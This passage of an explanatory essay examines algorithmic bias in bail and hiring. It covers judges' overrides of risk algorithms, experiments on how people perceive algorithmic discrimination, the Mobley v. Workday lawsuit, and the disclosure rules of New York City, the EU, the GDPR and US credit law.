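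Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, although the scores contained the same information as before. Albright argues that the recommendation made judges more lenient because the legislature that wrote the policy would share the blame if a released defendant later committed a violent crime.

The recommendations treated everyone with the same score alike, but Black defendants benefited less than white ones with identical scores. The main reason was that judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats both races equally. Suppose two judges each set lenient bail for 25% of moderate-risk defendants. After the reform, one of them does so for 45% and the other for 30%:

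| | First judge (45%) | Second judge (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants given lenient bail | 36 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 42% |
| Black defendants given lenient bail | 9 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 33% |

Both groups are better off than before, but a 9-point gap has opened between people with the same risk. Testing the algorithm or each judge separately would not reveal it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on an algorithm when they overrode it. They compared misconduct under each judge with what it would have been had the algorithm released the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, for example, the comparison is with the 80% whom the algorithm rates safest. Any difference in misconduct reflects how well she chooses whom to release, not how lenient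 she is.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on file, so the difference between them probably came from how they used information outside the file. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, an overreaction to vivid cases that fits Tversky and Kahneman's work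 on availability.

A court would have trouble picking out the good judges in advance, because they had about the same experience and political affiliations as the rest, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Banning overrides would reduce misconduct on average but waste the skill of the best tenth of judges. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule for human oversight suits everyone. Hiring may be similar, as managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse recruits in research they cite.

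Human review therefore removed bias when reviewers had relevant information that the model lacked and could separate it from irrelevant impressions. It added bias in Kentucky, where judges differed in how readily they accepted the same advice. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had only the résumés to judge from, and their decisions retained most of the bias.

### The will to correct

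People may be less inclined to demand a correction when a model discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports six studies of sexism, racism and ageism in hiring, whose participants included a broad sample of the British public and employees of Norwegian technology firms. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less likely to think the algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

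Participants were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after an algorithm had discriminated. If people assume that an algorithm has no prejudice, they may take its rejections as evidence about the group it rejects. This could matter more than the lack of outrage, because people would then mistake the model's error for a fact about the group.

Survey data suggest that this trust in algorithms' fairness is common even among people who dislike them. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 2,090 Americans about a program that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. About three-quarters said they wouldn't want to apply for such a job, but fewer than 2% of those gave bias or unfairness as a reason. Of those who would apply, 43% said the program would be fairer or less biased. Attitudes may have changed since then, because many more people have dealt with such systems.

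Other experiments are more encouraging. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge found in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) that people noticed more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, and were more likely to correct decisions they thought an algorithm had made. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the difference persisted when the researchers showed participants their own ratings and said an algorithm had produced them, so participants weren't simply reacting to worse decisions. It also persisted when they could earn a cash bonus for matching another participant's judgment of bias, and among members of the disadvantaged group.

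These results are compatible with those of Bigman and colleagues, whose participants compared an algorithm with another person who discriminated. Celiktutan and colleagues' participants compared an algorithm with themselves. They were about as good at seeing bias in other people's decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on their own, but they had trouble seeing their own bias. Attributing their decisions to an algorithm removed their reason to defend them.

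An employer could use this without letting a model screen applicants. The warehouse company could train a model on each recruiter's past decisions and show her how it scores pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex. If she would correct the model's scores, she has a reason to review her own decisions.

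## Who is entitled to examine or question a decision?

The warehouse company could test its recruiters because it holds their past decisions. The woman it rejected has only an email, so she needs someone with more access to look for discrimination, or a law that gives her some of that access. A lawsuit against Workday, a large vendor of recruiting software, shows that applicants may see little even after a court lets their claims go ahead.

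### Mobley v. Workday

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. One of the jobs matched work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m. He never saw a score, so he inferred from the number and timing of the rejections that software was responsible. His résumé didn't state his race or age, but it gave his graduation year, 1995, and his college, Morehouse, which is historically Black.

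Mobley sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, but in July 2024 she allowed his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended that impact.

Lin reasoned that because the employers came from many industries and all used Workday, 100 rejections made it plausible that its tools were screening people out for something other than their qualifications. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, and the same reasoning would be much weaker as proof. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate,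 Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application had that chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get 100 rejections in a row. But someone with a 2% chance each time would get no offer from 100 applications about 13% of the time. A run of rejections also doesn't show whether the cause was age, race or something else on the résumé.

Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed, because employers had allegedly given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, and the law applies whether a program or a person does that job. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone from historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they couldn't have intended to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

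In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. The company had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. According to HR Dive, she replied that even if the alleged discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to leave people uninformed about the case.

### The records the plaintiffs couldn't get

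The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' records of applicants. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, Beeler accepted that the data had some value as evidence. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but she held that this didn't oblige the company to hand over the tests.

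The applicant records belonged to the employers under Workday's standard contract, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes, so Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain them on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. She did order Workday to produce official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. (PYMNTS summarises another legal article as saying that Workday also had to produce historical data behind its audits, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.)

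The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame for how little information they had. In January 2026, the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they had received Workday's customer list the previous October and hadn't sent any subpoenas. Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

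### The June ruling and the position in December 2026

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the newer claims to proceed, but her ruling was largely procedural and didn't decide whether the tools discriminate. California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

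She also let Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, claim that the software can count signs of illness against an applicant. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example, the kind of proxy that may have lowered the warehouse applicant's score. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday had objected only that Hughes wasn't permitted to add this theory, not that her allegations were too weak.

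In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on.
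- For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last argument is weak because people mostly join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so they would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the features were biased. A controlled comparison would need everyone who applied, including those who got the job. The argument about missing ages is stronger. No analyst can measure an age gap without that data, so the case depends heavily on who holds the records.

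Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its tools consider only job qualifications and that rigorous testing confirms they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check that statement against the tests, because the tests are privileged. Lin will hear both November disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools treat any group unfairly.

### What four kinds of rule reveal

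Applicants can learn more without a lawsuit if a law requires disclosure. Four existing rules give different information to different people:

| Rule | Who learns what | Does it cover a person deciding without software? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The public sees pass rates by sex and race | No |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can inspect documentation and data | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The person affected gets an explanation of an automated decision | No, though she can ask for the personal data on file |
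| US credit law | A refused borrower gets the main reasons | Yes |

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it gives them an above-average score. It could expose a gap like the ones in the study of Eightfold's candidates. It would miss discrimination by age or disability, which it doesn't have to cover. Because it reports only outcomes, it would also have missed the bias in the health-care algorithm.

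In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city had sent complaints to the wrong place and made only superficial checks of published audits. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation for each day of unlawful use, but they do little to deter employers if the city doesn't look for violations. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers initially decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that publishes no audit may therefore be breaking the law or may have decided that it doesn't apply.

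The EU AI Act classes most systems for screening job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Makers of these systems must document how they work, examine the training data for bias, keep automatic logs and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

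Of the four rules, this one comes closest to giving an investigator what Obermeyer and colleagues had. A regulator who read that a model predicts promotion could ask whether managers promoted people fairly. But vendors of hiring and credit systems generally assess their own compliance before selling them, so a poor label may go unnoticed until a regulator asks for the file. The oversight duty could also achieve little, since people who reviewed a biased AI's recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed them.

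The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

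That is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same strengths and weaknesses. It could reveal that the company had used a wrong address or an input it should not have used. It wouldn't tell her whether people of another background needed a higher income to pass. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, makes a similar point about benefit claims, where explaining one refusal may not reveal a bias in the data.

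Smith also points out that the GDPR's protection against automated decisions applies only if they are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer could try to avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A recruiter who forms her own opinion still does not have to explain how she reached it.

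American lenders must tell applicants the specific main reasons for refusing them credit, or how to get those reasons. Saying that an applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The rule applies equally whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, and "not quite the right fit" wouldn't satisfy it in either case.

Stated reasons are most useful for catching errors in an applicant's file. A borrower told that she had too many late payments can check whether she had any. Reasons are less useful for detecting discrimination, because a lender can truthfully cite one applicant's short employment history while overlooking the same history in others. They may also be inaccurate, because a loan officer can misjudge her own motives and a post-hoc explanation of a model can be wrong.

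American employers have no general duty to explain a rejection. Mills reports that a lawsuit filed in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, instead alleges that the vendor scored applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer reporting law.

### The federal retreat from outcome tests

The EEOC had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September the EEOC instructed staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules, and in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the EEOC's use of the doctrine.

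This leaves fewer people able to run an outcome test, though it doesn't make the test less accurate. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has sued. Applicants usually have to get them through a lawsuit, as Mobley is trying to do. Paired tests are less affected, because a different answer when only the name changes is evidence of disparate treatment, which federal agencies still pursue.

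Private claims continue, and some states have instead tightened their rules. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned the use of AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Since October, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. A national employer may therefore still need to test outcomes to comply with state law.

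### The case for confidentiality

Paired tests and comparisons of outcomes don't require a model's weights, which a vendor may have spent years developing and has good reason to keep from competitors. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice said that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. This protects the secret from competitors without letting the company alone decide what counts as a trade secret.

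Applicants' privacy is harder to protect. Their files can contain medical leave and family history, and a test for racial or age gaps requires data on race or age. Removing names helps, and Maatman and colleagues report that the plaintiffs in the Workday case admitted they didn't need applicants' names. But if an employer had only two Native American applicants, a published pass rate of zero would reveal that neither passed. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine such small groups without publishing their results.

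Companies also worry that applicants will game a rule once they know it. If Amazon had published its models, applicants could have filled their résumés with "executed" and "captured". This matters less when applicants have to become more useful to gain a point, such as by earning a forklift licence for a warehouse job, than when they only have to change a verb. Publishing pass rates by group carries little of this risk, because applicants can't learn what to write from them.

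The argument for keeping bias tests privileged is that companies will look for problems more candidly if the results can't be used against them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct the testing for this reason, and Favro suggests limiting who sees the results. But privilege also lets a company find a gap, leave it in place and still advertise that it tests for bias. Connecticut gives companies some reason to disclose their tests, because its human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when it judges a claim.
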